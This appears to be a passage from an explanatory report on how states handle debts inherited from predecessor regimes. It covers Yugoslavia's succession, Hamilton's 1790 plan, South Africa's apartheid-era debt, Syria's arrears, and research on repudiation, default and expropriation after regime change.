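The first step was to trace each foreign loan to its final beneficiary. If a loan had paid for a factory in Macedonia, Macedonia owed it, even if a federal body had signed the contract. The treaty calls this "allocated debt". One loan from the US Export-Import Bank had financed the Krško nuclear power plant, a joint venture between Slovenia and Croatia. The Croatian news agency Hina reported that the bank agreed to split the debt equally and to drop a clause under which each country guaranteed the other's payments. Croatia's half came to $105 million, and its finance minister said the decision removed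 the main obstacle to a deal with the Paris Club.

Some loans had served the whole federation, for example by supporting its currency reserves, and could not be traced in this way. To divide this unallocated debt, the states and their creditors mostly used the "IMF key", the percentages that the IMF had set in December 1992 to divide Yugoslavia's position in the Fund. Vreme's *Splitting The Property* (1995) reported that the key was the only method left after Serbian and Croatian experts had between them rejected all the others.

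The 2001 treaty used a different key for the federation's foreign financial assets. The table applies both keys to $1 billion.

| State | IMF key | Share of $1 billion | 2001 key for financial assets | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia and Montenegro | 36.52% | $365.2 million | 38.0% | $380 million |
| Croatia | 28.49% | $284.9 million | 23.0% | $230 million |
| Slovenia | 16.39% | $163.9 million | 16.0% | $160 million |
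| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 13.20% | $132.0 million | 15.5% | $155 million |
| Macedonia | 5.40% | $54.0 million | 7.5% | $75 million |

For each billion dollars divided, Croatia lost the most from the change, about $55 million, while Bosnia and Macedonia each gained more than $20 million. Under the keys, a state's share of the assets could also differ from its share of the debts, whereas the Soviet republics had agreed on one percentage for both. On these figures, Croatia took on 28.49 per cent of the unallocated debt but received 23 per cent of the money.

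The choice of key caused a long quarrel. Croatia and Slovenia, the richest republics, wanted the IMF key because they had contributed most to the federation. The alternative, a formula modelled on the European Central Bank's, would have favoured the poorer republics, according to Central Banking's *Failure to reach agreement over ex-Yugo gold*. In April 2001 the five states used the IMF key to divide the gold, reserves and shares at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks in Basel. They agreed that this would set no precedent, and the following month they settled on the other key for the remaining assets.

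On paper those assets were worth slightly more than $1 billion: $70 million in gold, $308 million in foreign commercial banks and $646 million in joint-venture banks abroad that Yugoslavia had partly owned. The states divided the gold and the commercial bank deposits. But the joint-venture banks held a very different sum from the one in the treaty, Škrk and colleagues report, and by 2015 the states still had not divided it. On the gold and commercial bank deposits alone, the 2001 key cost Croatia about $21 million.

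Property inside the old federation went to whichever state it was in, without valuation or compensation. This favoured the government in Belgrade, the former capital, but avoided an argument that might never have ended. Belgrade had wanted to divide nearly all "social property" (collectively owned enterprises and buildings) that more than one republic or the federal budget had helped to create. That would have given it claims to businesses all over Slovenia and Croatia. The other four states wanted to divide only what had belonged to the federation and its institutions.

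The states divided the 123 embassies, consulates and residences abroad by a third key, which gave Bosnia and Macedonia larger shares than the IMF key would have. Each state got one building immediately. Bosnia chose the London embassy, Croatia the Paris embassy and Slovenia the Washington embassy, while Macedonia and the Federal Republic took other buildings in Paris.

### How Slovenia and Croatia settled early

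Slovenia and Croatia dealt with the commercial banks of the London Club without waiting for Belgrade. A 1988 agreement covering Yugoslavia's main debt to these banks made the large banks of the different republics jointly liable. A foreign creditor could therefore try to collect the whole debt from a Slovenian bank, which was more likely to have money than a Serbian one under UN sanctions.

In 1994 Slovenia protected its two largest banks by splitting them. New banks took over the assets, and the old ones kept the obligations from before independence. The government wanted to stop foreign creditors from collecting more than it thought Slovenia owed, according to The Moscow Times' *Slovenia Eases Debt*. The split also pressured the creditors to negotiate, since the old banks had little worth seizing.

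STA's *Slovene Delegation and Consortium of Commercial Banks Reach an Agreement* reports that in June 1995 Slovenia and a committee of creditor banks agreed in New York to exchange part of the banks' claims for new Slovenian government bonds. Slovenia accepted 18 per cent of the unallocated debt, more than its 16.39 per cent share under the IMF key. Croatia made a similar deal in 1996, accepting 29.5 per cent when its share under the key was 28.49 per cent.

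The extra that Slovenia and Croatia agreed to pay was a reasonable price for ending joint liability. On a debt of $1 billion, Slovenia agreed to pay $180 million, which was $16.1 million more than its IMF share. Without a deal, creditors could in principle have pursued it for the other $836 million too. If the alternative was some risk of owing the full debt, the deal made sense for Slovenia as long as that risk was above about 2 per cent. For Croatia, the threshold was about 1.4 per cent. The real risk is unknown, because creditors would have struggled to collect such sums and would probably have settled for less.

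Both countries also gained access to the bond market. Slovenia sold its first Eurobond, a bond issued to foreign investors, in 1996, and Croatia followed in 1997. AIM Press' *Definite Secession?* reported that an IMF delegation was pleased with the Slovenian deal and that Slovenia expected it to bring more foreign investment. The National Bank of Yugoslavia and others sued over the exchange offer in the High Court in London, according to STA's *Slovene Ministry of Finance and Bank of Slovenia Write to Creditors*, but Slovenia went ahead with it.

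Belgrade settled last and got the best terms. The Paris Club cancelled about two thirds of its debt under a deal of November 2001, and the London Club wrote off 62 per cent in 2004. The 62 per cent reduction would have cut Belgrade's IMF share of a $1 billion debt from $365 million to about $139 million, less than Slovenia, a much smaller country, had accepted. The other four successor states had promised in the 2001 treaty not to sue Belgrade over these debts, whatever terms it obtained.

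Belgrade's debt relief does not show that Slovenia and Croatia should have waited. The relief came after a decade of war, sanctions and lost credit, and from governments that wanted Milošević's successors to do well. Slovenia was the richest of the republics and could hardly have claimed the same hardship.

### The savers at Ljubljanska banka and Investbanka

Many Yugoslavs kept their savings in German marks or other hard currencies because they did not trust the dinar. The federation guaranteed these deposits. During the monetary crisis of the 1980s, the banks passed much of this foreign currency to the National Bank in Belgrade and received dinar loans in exchange. The government restricted withdrawals, and the accounts were still frozen when the country broke up.

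Whether savers got their money back depended on where they had opened their accounts. Slovenia took over the guarantee for every bank branch on its own territory, whatever the saver's citizenship. Under the same rule, Bosnia should have paid customers of the Sarajevo branch of Ljubljanska banka, a Slovenian bank. Croatia instead held that the state where a bank had its head office should pay. Bosnia at first accepted responsibility for foreign banks' branches and let savers use their claims to buy state-owned flats and companies. But in 2004 its larger entity, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, limited repayment to domestic banks. After that, nobody was willing to repay customers of Ljubljanska banka in Sarajevo or of the Serbian bank Investbanka in Tuzla.

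Each principle suited the state that argued for it. Ljubljanska banka had collected large deposits in Croatia and Bosnia, so a rule based on the location of a bank's head office would have been expensive for Slovenia. The territorial principle had some logic, because banks had mostly lent the dinars to companies in the savers' own republic. But the savers had made their contracts with a bank and had no say in where it lent the money.

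Croatia let its citizens transfer their claims on Ljubljanska banka to Croatian banks and turned those claims into Croatian public debt. When the Croatian and Slovenian finance ministers met in the 1990s, the transferred claims came to 560 million German marks, according to the Croatian news agency Hina. Savers who had kept their accounts at Ljubljanska banka were owed another 309 million marks. The ministers agreed that these savers should get their money back, but most of them were still waiting years later.

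The 2001 treaty required the five states to negotiate over the guarantees "without delay", with the Bank for International Settlements as host. Škrk and colleagues say Croatia then refused to continue the talks for almost ten years. Croatia had little reason to negotiate if it thought Slovenia owed the money.

Three Bosnian savers took all five states to the European Court of Human Rights. On 16 July 2014, in *Ališić and Others*, the court's Grand Chamber held that Slovenia had violated the property rights of the two who had saved with Ljubljanska banka, and that Serbia had violated those of the third, who had saved with Investbanka. It found no violation by Bosnia, Croatia or Macedonia. Both banks were state-owned, and Yugoslav law made a bank liable for deposits at its branches. The court also counted the 1994 split against Slovenia because the state, in protecting itself from foreign banks,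 had moved most of Ljubljanska banka's assets out of the savers' reach.

Slovenia and Serbia argued that the matter belonged in the succession talks. The court accepted that states have some freedom in such matters, but it did not accept that savers should have to wait more than twenty years for governments to agree. It gave both states one year to start repaying everyone in the same position, on the same terms as savers at the banks' domestic branches.

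Slovenia passed a repayment law in 2015, and Serbia followed in 2016, after the deadline. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with the court's judgments, closed the case against Slovenia in 2018 and the one against Serbia in 2020. The savers succeeded because they had a right of their own that they could assert in an international court. Without that right, they would have depended on the five governments reaching a deal.

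The ruling did not cover people whom another state had already repaid, so it left open whether Slovenia owed anything for the deposits that Croatia had taken over. Croatian banks pursued those claims in Croatian courts against Ljubljanska banka and its successor, and in 2018 Slovenia passed a law to compensate the successor for any losses. Slovenia complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Croatian courts had kept Ljubljanska banka from collecting debts from Croatian companies. In 2020 the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, because a state could not bring such a case on behalf of a bank it controlled.

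### The unfinished division

By 2015 the successor states had allocated more than 60 per cent of the diplomatic properties, but Serbia had not yet handed over many of them. The most valuable buildings, including those in New York, Moscow, New Delhi and Tokyo, were still undivided, as were the old army's equipment and its missions abroad. Researchers from the other states had trouble getting military, police and bank records from the archives in Belgrade.

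The successor states struggled to divide even small debts. The federation had left $1,254,230 in unpaid UN contributions, and in 2008 the General Assembly told the successors to divide the bill, taking the 2001 key into account. Slovenia's 16 per cent would have been about $200,000. Seven years later the five had still not agreed on their shares, though they had divided a similar debt to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

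Slovenia later found that it still owed the United States part of the unallocated debt, which nobody had officially reported to it when it made its original Paris Club deal. It agreed to pay 16.39 per cent, the IMF share, according to The Slovenia Times' *Deal Signed with US to Repay Share of Ex-Yugoslavia's Debt*.

Several of these items, particularly the military property and the dispute over the transferred savings, are probably still unsettled in 2026, because the treaty gives no one the power to impose a division. Its main committee met only three times in the treaty's first eleven years in force. A state can ask an outside expert for a binding ruling on what a term in the treaty means, but the expert may not decide how to apply it. Any other outside decision needs the consent of the states in the dispute, so a government that already holds a building or a file can keep it by refusing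 consent.

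## New governments that chose to pay: the United States in 1790 and South Africa in 1994

The new governments of the United States in 1790 and South Africa in 1994 both paid the debts they inherited, though the Americans treated some creditors far better than others. The Yugoslav republics could argue for a decade about which of them owed the old federation's debts, but in these two cases it was clear who owed them, because the state was the same and only its government was new. The American debts had paid for the revolution that the new leaders had fought, while the South African debts had helped to support the regime that kept the new president, Nelson Mandela, in prison.

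### Article VI and the Confederation's debts

The Continental Congress and the thirteen states paid for the war against Britain by borrowing, giving IOUs to soldiers and suppliers, and printing money. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, Congress could not levy taxes. Hall and Sargent (2013) report in *Fiscal Discriminations in Three Wars* that in 1784 Congress owed $2 million in interest and received $723,000 in revenue. Congress twice asked for the power to tax imports, but this required every state's consent. Rhode Island blocked the first request and New York the second, as Sargent (2011) recounts in his Nobel lecture, *United States then, Europe now*.

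In the mid-1780s Congress's debt sold for 10 or 20 cents on the dollar. Sargent thinks that even at that price, buyers were betting on a political upheaval that would favour creditors, much as buyers of tsarist bonds in 1918 were betting on a White victory. The upheaval came with the Constitution drafted in 1787, which gave Congress the power to tax.

Article VI of the Constitution made the old debts "as valid against the United States under this Constitution as under the Confederation". Madison, in *Federalist, no. 43*, said this only restated existing law and may have been included to reassure foreign creditors, who had heard of the "pretended doctrine" that a change of political system has "the magical effect of dissolving its moral obligations". Taft applied the same rule of continuity, that a state's obligations survive a change of government, to Costa Rica 135 years later.

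According to the Heritage Foundation's *Debt Assumption*, the drafters first considered giving Congress the power to "fulfil the engagements" of its predecessor. The final wording of Article VI ruled out repudiation by keeping the creditors' claims alive, but it did not say when or how Congress would pay them. The new government could therefore still default on these claims, which had gone largely unpaid under the Confederation.

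### Hamilton's plan

Alexander Hamilton, the first treasury secretary, set out how to pay in his *Report on Public Credit* in January 1790. He put the foreign debt at $11.7 million and the domestic debt at $42.4 million, and estimated that the states owed another $25 million. *Financial Foundations* (Sylla, 2009) shows that these debts were far beyond the government's means. Interest on the original terms would have cost $4.6 million a year, while federal revenue in 1790 was $1.6 million. In March the Treasury had to borrow $100,000 to cover expenses including the salaries of members of Congress.

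Hamilton proposed to honour the foreign debt on its exact terms, taking new loans abroad to repay the principal. He had already written privately to the Marquis de Lafayette in Paris to ask whether France might postpone some repayments, adding that the offer should look unsolicited. He also proposed to cut the interest rate on the domestic debt from 6 per cent to about 4. He hoped domestic creditors would agree "cheerfully", since the taxes needed to pay them in full might provoke a revolt that left them with less.

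Congress adopted most of the plan in August 1790. The table shows what Congress offered for each kind of claim and what Hall and Sargent calculate the offer was worth in the Philadelphia market at the end of the year.

| Old claim of $100 | What Congress offered | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Continental loans and IOUs | $66.67 in 6% bonds and $33.33 in 6% bonds that paid no interest until 1801 | $75 |
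| State debts | $44.44 in 6% bonds, $22.22 in deferred 6% bonds and $33.33 in 3% bonds | $65 |
| Unpaid interest on Continental debt | $100 in 3% bonds | $45 |
| Continental paper money | One cent on the dollar | $1 |

Hamilton had wanted to pay the same rate on unpaid interest as on the principal, but Congress set a lower one. The exchange was voluntary, and by the end of 1794 holders had turned in 98 per cent of the domestic debt.

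Holders of paper money fared much worse. About $80 million was still outstanding, and redeeming it at face value would have roughly doubled the federal debt. People turned in about $6 million worth at a cent on the dollar and kept the rest, hoping for a better offer that never came. Hall and Sargent call this a virtual repudiation. It was probably less harsh than it sounds, because the notes had lost most of their value by 1780 and few holders can have acquired them at anything near face value. Still, the usual account that the founders honoured their debts omits this money, the largest class of paper they had issued.

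### Later buyers and state debts

Many soldiers had sold their IOUs to speculators soon after receiving them. James Madison, by then a congressman, wanted to limit later buyers' gains and compensate the people who had sold to them at a loss. His supporters thought it unreasonable to pay twenty shillings to someone who had bought the claim for three or four.

Hamilton replied that the government had promised to pay the first holder "or his assignee", and that Article VI had preserved this promise. If a government could later ask what each buyer had paid, bonds would be harder to sell, and lenders would demand higher interest from the start. Hamilton also thought the sellers had bet against American credit while the buyers had bet on it. This argument is weak, since a soldier who sold because he needed cash was not really betting. The argument about resale is much better, and Congress accepted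 it.

Hamilton's argument that the contracts protected later buyers sits oddly with the rest of his plan, because the same contracts promised 6 per cent interest and he wanted to pay less. He answered that creditors could agree to a lower rate, whereas Madison's scheme would have taken money from buyers without their consent. That difference is real, but creditors had little choice when their only alternative was to rely on a nearly bankrupt Treasury.

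Hamilton's proposal that the federal government take over the states' debts caused a longer fight. He argued that most of the money had paid for a common war, and that the federal and state governments would compete for the same taxes if both had large debts to pay. Southern congressmen at first defeated the proposal. In June 1790 Thomas Jefferson gave a dinner at which Madison agreed to find some southern votes, and Hamilton agreed to help move the capital to the Potomac.

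Sargent argues that taking on the states' debts gave their creditors a reason to support federal taxes, since the Constitution had moved the best source of revenue, import duties, from the states to the federal government. Sylla cites research showing that states could then cut their direct taxes by 75 to 90 per cent. Albert Gallatin, a later treasury secretary, calculated in 1796 that Congress had taken on $10.9 million more than it needed to, because it had not waited to work out what each state had contributed to the war. Hamilton answered that the country as a whole owed the same amount either way.

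### What happened to American credit

Someone who bought $100 of Continental IOUs for $20 in the mid-1780s had bonds worth $75 by the end of 1790. The new 6 per cent bonds later rose to their full face value, partly because investors could use them to pay for three quarters of their shares in the new Bank of the United States. By 1795 the government had replaced its debt to France with new loans, mostly raised through Dutch bankers. It borrowed again to buy Louisiana from Napoleon in 1803. But during the War of 1812 it had to sell bonds at discounts of 12 to 20 per cent.

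It is tempting to conclude that paying the old debts restored the country's credit, but the new power to tax could explain much of the recovery. In Sargent's formula, the value of a government's debt today, $b_t$, is the sum of the budget surpluses, $s$, that lenders expect before interest payments, discounted at the gross interest rate $R$:

$$b_t=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\frac{E(s_{t+j})}{R^{j}}$$

Hamilton's plan cost about $3.2 million a year in interest. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, an annual surplus of that size supports a debt of about $57 million. If lenders see a one in five chance that the government will raise this money, the same debt is worth about $11 million, or 20 cents on the dollar. Without taxes, even a perfectly honest government's debt would have been worth no more. Federal revenue in fact rose from $1.6 million in 1790 to $6.1 million in 1795.

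The evidence about motives is clearer. Hamilton wrote that every nation must expect emergencies in which it needs to borrow, and that lenders charge "an extravagant premium" when its credit is in doubt. He also thought safe, tradable bonds would serve as a kind of money and help commerce. But Americans, some of them influential, held most of the debt, and Sargent accepts "a grain of truth" in the historian Charles Beard's controversial account of the framers, which stressed their financial motives.

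The treatment of paper money had a lasting effect too. The government issued short-term notes to help pay for another war with Britain, and in 1816 the treasury secretary still called such notes an "embarrassment". Hall and Sargent conclude that the United States acquired two reputations in 1790, a good one for its bonds and a bad one for its money.

### South Africa's inherited debt

In July 1985 South Africa's white-minority government declared a state of emergency, and the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to the country. Other banks followed. In September the government suspended repayment of about $14 billion of the country's $24 billion foreign debt but kept paying interest. South African banks and companies, rather than the central government, owed much of this money. The creditors accepted a series of partial repayments, and a final agreement in 1993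 left about $5 billion to repay by 2001.

Campaigners saw the debt as obviously unjust. Probe International's *Free Nelson Mandela* (1999) imagines the bankers handing Mandela a bill for more than £10 billion and explaining, "It was expensive to keep you in prison, sir." It also complains that the bankers never tried to collect from the white minority, which is an exaggeration, since its government paid interest and made partial repayments.

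The central government's debt was mostly domestic. The Helen Suzman Foundation's *Odious debt, hopeless theory* puts the inherited total at R192.2 billion, excluding the debts of the "homelands", the territories assigned to black South Africans under apartheid. Jubilee 2000, a campaign for debt cancellation, put the "apartheid debt" at R86.7 billion in 1993, according to Probe International's *Unforgivable* (1999), so the two figures evidently measure different things.

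The campaign against apartheid-era debt grew after the African National Congress (ANC), the party that won the 1994 election, had already decided to pay. Activists founded Jubilee South Africa in 1998. The Mail & Guardian's *Jubilee pushing ahead with foreign reparations* (2003) reported that Fatima Meer, a former member of parliament, said 20 per cent of the budget went on servicing debt from a government "which did not represent us". Others sued the lenders. *What Right Does an Odious Government Have to Borrow?* (Kremer and Jayachandran, 2002) describes a $50 billion class action in New York against Citigroup and two Swiss banks for propping up apartheid.

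Under Sack's conditions, the case was strong for some loans and weak for others. Few foreign bankers in the 1980s could have claimed not to know what the government did to its opponents. But the Helen Suzman Foundation points out that some late borrowing had paid for higher teachers' salaries, which the unions had demanded.

Walker and Nattrass (2002), in *'Don't owe, won't pay!'*, add that most of the debt by then dated from after apartheid, and that most of it was domestic and tradable. The foundation's figures support the first point, since it expected the debt to reach R478 billion by 2000, which would make about 60 per cent of it new. Campaigners could fairly reply that the ANC had borrowed partly to pay interest on the debt it inherited. The second point is harder to answer, because by 2002 a repudiation would have imposed losses on whoever held the bonds at the time, including South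 African savers.

Civil servants' pensions made repudiation harder still. The outgoing government had moved to a fully funded pension system, in which a fund holds assets to cover future pensions. Much of the fund was in government bonds. Green Left's *South Africa*, which takes the campaigners' side, suggests that the old regime feared the ANC would not pay its officials' pensions. An unfunded pension depends on the willingness of later governments to pay it. Once the fund held government bonds, a new government could not cancel them without either hurting pensioners or guaranteeing their pensions itself. Green Left thinks the new government could have guaranteed the pensions.

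### Why the ANC paid

Ministers argued that cancelling the foreign debt would save little, because little of the government's debt was foreign, and that refusing to pay would frighten away investors. Walker and Nattrass agree that repudiation would probably have seriously harmed investment and growth, although they think a voluntary cancellation by creditors would have been different.

The ANC signalled its intentions before it took power by joining the outgoing government in approving an $850 million loan from the International Monetary Fund in December 1993. Mandela then kept the previous government's finance minister, Derek Keys, for his first months in office, as well as the central bank governor. In December 1994 South Africa sold $750 million of bonds to international investors. Trevor Manuel, who became finance minister in 1996, set a strict target for cutting the deficit. Finance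 & Development's *Putting People First* (2021) reports that economic growth in 2006 was the strongest in over twenty years. That was twelve years after the decision to pay, and the end of sanctions and a worldwide commodity boom must also have helped.

Mandela's government was more generous as a creditor, and cancelled the debt that Namibia still owed South Africa for loans from the colonial period. South Africa had ruled Namibia until 1990, although the International Court of Justice had found its presence there illegal in 1971. Under the 1983 Vienna Convention's rule for former colonies, Namibia would not have inherited such debts. The ANC therefore accepted for Namibia much the same argument that it declined to use for itself. The two choices are easier to reconcile because a government can forgive what others owe it without making its own lenders nervous.

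### Syria's arrears to the World Bank

Syria's new government also began by clearing an old debt, with money from Saudi Arabia and Qatar. In May 2025, five months after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, the two countries paid the $15.5 million that Syria owed the World Bank's fund for poor countries. The Bank does not give new money to countries in arrears, so the payment made Syria eligible again, and in June the Bank approved a $146 million grant to repair the country's electricity network. The grant was more than nine times the payment, which made clearing the debt an easy decision.

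In December 2026 the same government refused to pay anything on Assad's much larger debts to Iran and Russia. Syria has thus treated its creditors according to what it can still hope to get from them. This fits a narrow form of the theory that states pay to regain credit, in which a state pays only the lenders it needs.

### What lenders learn from a payment

Michael Tomz, a political scientist, developed a broader version in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007). He argues that investors sort governments into types. "Stalwarts" pay even in hard times, "fair-weather" borrowers pay only in good times, and "lemons" may default even when they could afford to pay. Investors know little about a new borrower, so they charge it extra until it builds a record. A government that pays during a slump improves its reputation more than one that pays during a boom. When a new government takes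 over, investors reassess which type they are dealing with.

Tomz's evidence is strongest for the nineteenth century. In his study of thirty countries in 1872, summarized by Tomz and Wright, new borrowers and past defaulters paid more than 8 per cent to borrow, while countries with good records paid about 5.5 per cent. Of sixteen countries that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, only Greece managed to borrow while in default, and it needed guarantees from Britain, France and Russia.

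More recent evidence is mixed. One study found that countries that had defaulted paid interest rates 3 to 4 percentage points higher than others, while another found that defaults in the 1930s hardly affected borrowing costs in the 1970s. Lenders to risky countries earned no more in the long run than they would have on safer bonds, which supports Tomz's idea that high rates reflect expected losses. If lenders were charging extra as a punishment, they should have earned more.

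In 1995 the economists Harold Cole, James Dow and William English proposed a model that fits successor governments even more closely. In it, a country's government changes from time to time between a patient type, which values future credit, and an impatient type, which defaults. Lenders cannot see which type is in power. After a default, a patient government can show lenders that it is patient by paying something on the old debt, as long as the payment is large enough that an impatient government would not copy it.

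A simplified example shows how large that is. Suppose access to credit would bring a country benefits of $B$ = 1 billion dollars a year, starting next year, and a patient government values each year at $\beta$ = 0.9 of the one before. Access is then worth 9 billion dollars to it. An impatient government wants only the first new loan, $L$ = 2 billion, which it does not intend to repay. A payment $P$ therefore identifies the patient government if

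$$L<P<\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}B$$

Here that means anything between 2 and 9 billion. The condition does not depend on the size of the old debt, so a partial payment can be enough. The United States could therefore recover its credit after paying domestic creditors less than it owed them.

The model works less well for South Africa. If little of the government's debt was foreign, paying it was a cheap signal, and most of the cost came from continuing to pay pension funds, banks and savers at home. The ANC had good domestic reasons to do that even if it never wanted another foreign loan. Syria's payment worked because of a World Bank rule, and it could not have been a signal of this kind because Saudi Arabia and Qatar bore the cost.

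### Whether markets would forgive a repudiation

In *Rethinking Sovereign Debt* (2014), which Gill reviews in *Rethinking sovereign default*, the law professor Odette Lienau disputes the assumption that refusing to pay an old regime's debts must ruin a new one's credit. She argues that investors can recognize that such a refusal may be a poor guide to whether the new regime will pay its own debts. How they react depends on prevailing ideas about legitimate government and on how hard lenders are competing for business.

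Lienau's main example is Soviet Russia. In the 1920s several American banks tried to arrange long-term Soviet bond issues, and Gill reports that only the US government's hostility stopped them. This is evidence against an automatic boycott, but it does not show that the bonds would have sold at a reasonable price, because banks earn fees for arranging an issue, while the customers who buy the bonds bear the loss if the borrower defaults. Lienau herself thinks the Soviets did themselves great harm by insisting on principle, and that pleading poverty might have served them better.

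She and Tomz disagree less than they first appear to. Both think investors try to work out what kind of government they face, but they differ on what investors can learn from a repudiation. An investor might take it as a judgment on one fallen regime, or as a sign that the new rulers will look for reasons not to pay their own debts either. Russia was counting on investors to make this kind of distinction in 1998, when it stopped paying Soviet debts but kept paying its own foreign bonds.

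Lienau also argues that repudiation has become harder since the Second World War, and especially since the 1970s, as lenders and governments have increasingly treated honouring a previous regime's debts as the only respectable position. She finds no repudiation on principle in Nicaragua, Iran or the Philippines, all of which overthrew dictators in the 1970s and 1980s. If she is right, the ANC may have been right to expect punishment for repudiating in 1994, even if its moral case was better than the Bolsheviks'.

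Gill notes that her argument explains how the norm of repayment put pressure on very different countries better than it explains why some regimes repudiated their debts and others did not. Iraq had a strong case against Saddam's debts, and American officials urged it to repudiate them, but it still negotiated. South Africa would have been the best test of Lienau's view, because its new government was widely admired and its old one widely condemned, but it paid, so nobody learned how lenders would have reacted to a refusal.

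## How often regime change leads to default, repudiation or expropriation

Changes of regime have rarely led governments to repudiate foreign debt outright, although most such repudiations have followed one. By a rough calculation, governments that took power by force have cancelled debts inherited from private foreign lenders between 1 and 5 per cent of the time. They have defaulted or seized foreign companies more often. South Africa's decision not to repudiate its debts in 1994 was therefore much more typical than Lenin's decree cancelling Russia's.

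### The ten total losses

*Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) measures what private foreign creditors lost in 327 debt restructurings between 1815 and 2023. The average loss, or haircut, was 42 per cent. Governments often restructure the same debt several times before a default ends, so the paper also combines the losses within each of 205 default episodes, which gives an average of 46 per cent. For example, if a government cuts half of its debt by 40 per cent and later cuts all the remaining debt by 30 per cent, creditors are left with 80 per cent of their original claims after the first deal and 56 per cent after the second, a combined haircut of 44 per cent.

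About half of the restructurings only postponed payments, without reducing the face value of the debt. Creditors lost everything in ten cases, or 3 per cent of the restructurings. If each case counts as one episode, that is nearly 5 per cent of the 205 episodes.

| Debtor and start of default | What happened | Political change |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1823 | The restored absolute monarchy repudiated the liberal government's debts | New government |
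| Portugal, 1834 | The debts of Dom Miguel became void after his fall | New government |
| Mexico, 1865 | The restored republic rejected Maximilian's debts | New government |
| Dominican Republic, 1872 | Parliament declared the debts illegitimate | None listed |
| Ottoman Empire, 1915 | The empire broke up | End of the state |
| Russia, 1917 | Lenin's government cancelled all foreign debts | New government |
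| China, 1938 | Mao's government repudiated the debts after 1949 | New government |
| Lithuania, 1940 | The Soviet Union annexed the country | End of the state |
| Latvia, 1940 | The Soviet Union annexed the country | End of the state |
| Cuba, 1960 | Fidel Castro's government repudiated all foreign debts | New government |

Six of the ten cases followed a change of government in a state that survived, and three followed the end of the state. Only the Dominican case involved neither. Graf von Luckner and colleagues give amounts for eight of the cases, and Russia accounts for nearly two thirds of the inflation-adjusted total.

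Creditors lost between 95 and 98 per cent in seven more cases. Romania and Yugoslavia stopped paying in the early 1930s and repudiated their debts after the Second World War, under new communist governments. Nicaragua's default began with the revolution of 1979 and lasted until 2007. The other four were Peru, Liberia, Yemen and Turkey, which still owed Ottoman debt.

Nicaragua's creditors lost 96 per cent even though, according to Odette Lienau's research, its revolutionary government never repudiated the debts on principle. A government that acknowledges its debts but doesn't pay for 28 years can cost its creditors almost as much as one that repudiates them.

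The most recent total loss on the list is Cuba's, from 1960. The data cover only debts to private creditors, so they would exclude Syria's December 2026 refusal to pay the governments of Iran and Russia. The list also omits selective repudiations, such as Costa Rica's annulment of the Tinoco contracts.

### How much a revolution adds to creditors' losses

Creditors lost an average of 57 per cent in defaults involving a revolution and 38 per cent in other defaults. The difference in Graf von Luckner and colleagues' regression is 18.8 percentage points, but it falls to 6.5 points when they add six other variables, including the country's income, its debt before the default and the length of the default. The smaller figure is also much less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 14 points.

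The paper does not explain the fall, but the length of the default probably accounts for much of it. Each extra year in default is associated with a further loss of 2.5 points. If, for example, a revolution prolonged a default by five years, the larger regression would attribute 12.5 points of the loss to the delay and only 6.5 to the revolution, although the revolution caused both. The total, 19 points, is almost the original figure. The paper reports that political upheaval lengthened many defaults before the Second World War.

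The second regression also covers only 164 restructurings, compared with 320 in the first, because figures on debt and income are missing for many of the others. Most of the missing cases are probably old, and they may include some of the total losses.

The paper treats a default as revolutionary if a revolution took place at any point during it, and a long default has more time to overlap with one. China, for example, stopped paying in 1938, eleven years before the communists won. Some of the 18.8 points may therefore arise because long defaults are both costly and likely to include a revolution. So 6.5 is probably too low for the full effect of a revolution, and 18.8 may well be too high.

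Neither number measures how likely a revolution is to cause a default, because the data include only defaults that ended in a restructuring or repudiation, and so exclude revolutionary governments that paid on time.

### Irregular leaders and the risk of default

To estimate the likelihood of default, researchers also need to study leaders who kept paying. In *Leaders and Default*, Shea and Poast (2020) compared regular changes of leader between 1875 and 2015 with irregular ones, such as coups, that broke the country's normal rules. They found that an irregular change raised the odds of a default beginning by more than 300 per cent.

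They suggest two reasons. Leaders who took power irregularly are more likely to lose it soon, so they care more about the money they save now than about future credit. The confusion of an irregular transition also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a default, so defaulting does less damage to the new leader's reputation.

An increase of 300 per cent in the odds does not mean that default becomes likely. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raising them by 300 per cent multiplies them by four, which turns a probability $p$ into

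$$p'=\frac{4p}{1+3p}$$

An irregular change of leader raises a country's chance of defaulting from 2 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, or from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. These starting points are assumptions, but both are plausible for a single year, and in both cases the new leader will probably not default.

Coups are also more common in countries whose economies are already in trouble, and such countries default more often anyway. The result held up across many versions of Shea and Poast's statistical model, but no model can fully separate the effect of a coup from that of the crisis that helped cause it.

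Governments can default for political reasons without a change of leader. Italy, Turkey and Japan suspended payments to creditors in enemy countries at the start of the Second World War, according to *Sovereign Defaults and Debt Restructurings* (2012).

### The governments that seized foreign companies

Most counts of expropriation build on the work of Stephen Kobrin, a political scientist who recorded seizures in developing countries from 1960 to 1979. Michael Minor extended the count to 1992, and Chris Hajzler continued it into the 2000s. Kobrin counted "acts", each being the forced divestment of any number of foreign firms in one industry in one country in one year. The seizure of 233 Sri Lankan tea estates could therefore count as a single act, the same as the seizure of one giant copper company.

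A small number of governments carried out most expropriations. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, found 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. Twenty-eight governments carried out 374 of them, averaging about 13 each. These countries had more than 300 governments in that period, and the other governments averaged fewer than one act each.

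Twenty-eight governments nationalized foreign firms in every major sector, from banking to manufacturing, and about two thirds of them had come to power violently. Sixteen took power through a coup or revolution, and three after violent struggles for independence. Seven others had won elections or led popular independence movements. The last two, in Morocco and in Trinidad and Tobago, seem to have nationalized firms to win over radical opponents.

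Kennedy argues that leaders who overthrow a discredited government see its contracts as equally discredited. But violent overthrow alone was not enough to cause mass expropriation. Nearly all the countries where it followed also had a colonial past or foreign owners in control of industries such as oil or copper. Salvador Allende's elected government also carried out mass expropriations in Chile, where foreign companies dominated copper mining.

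Castro's government nationalized foreign businesses across the Cuban economy in 1960, but it is missing from Kennedy's 28, most likely because the underlying data leave Cuba out. If so, the data omit one of the clearest cases of a revolution followed by mass expropriation.

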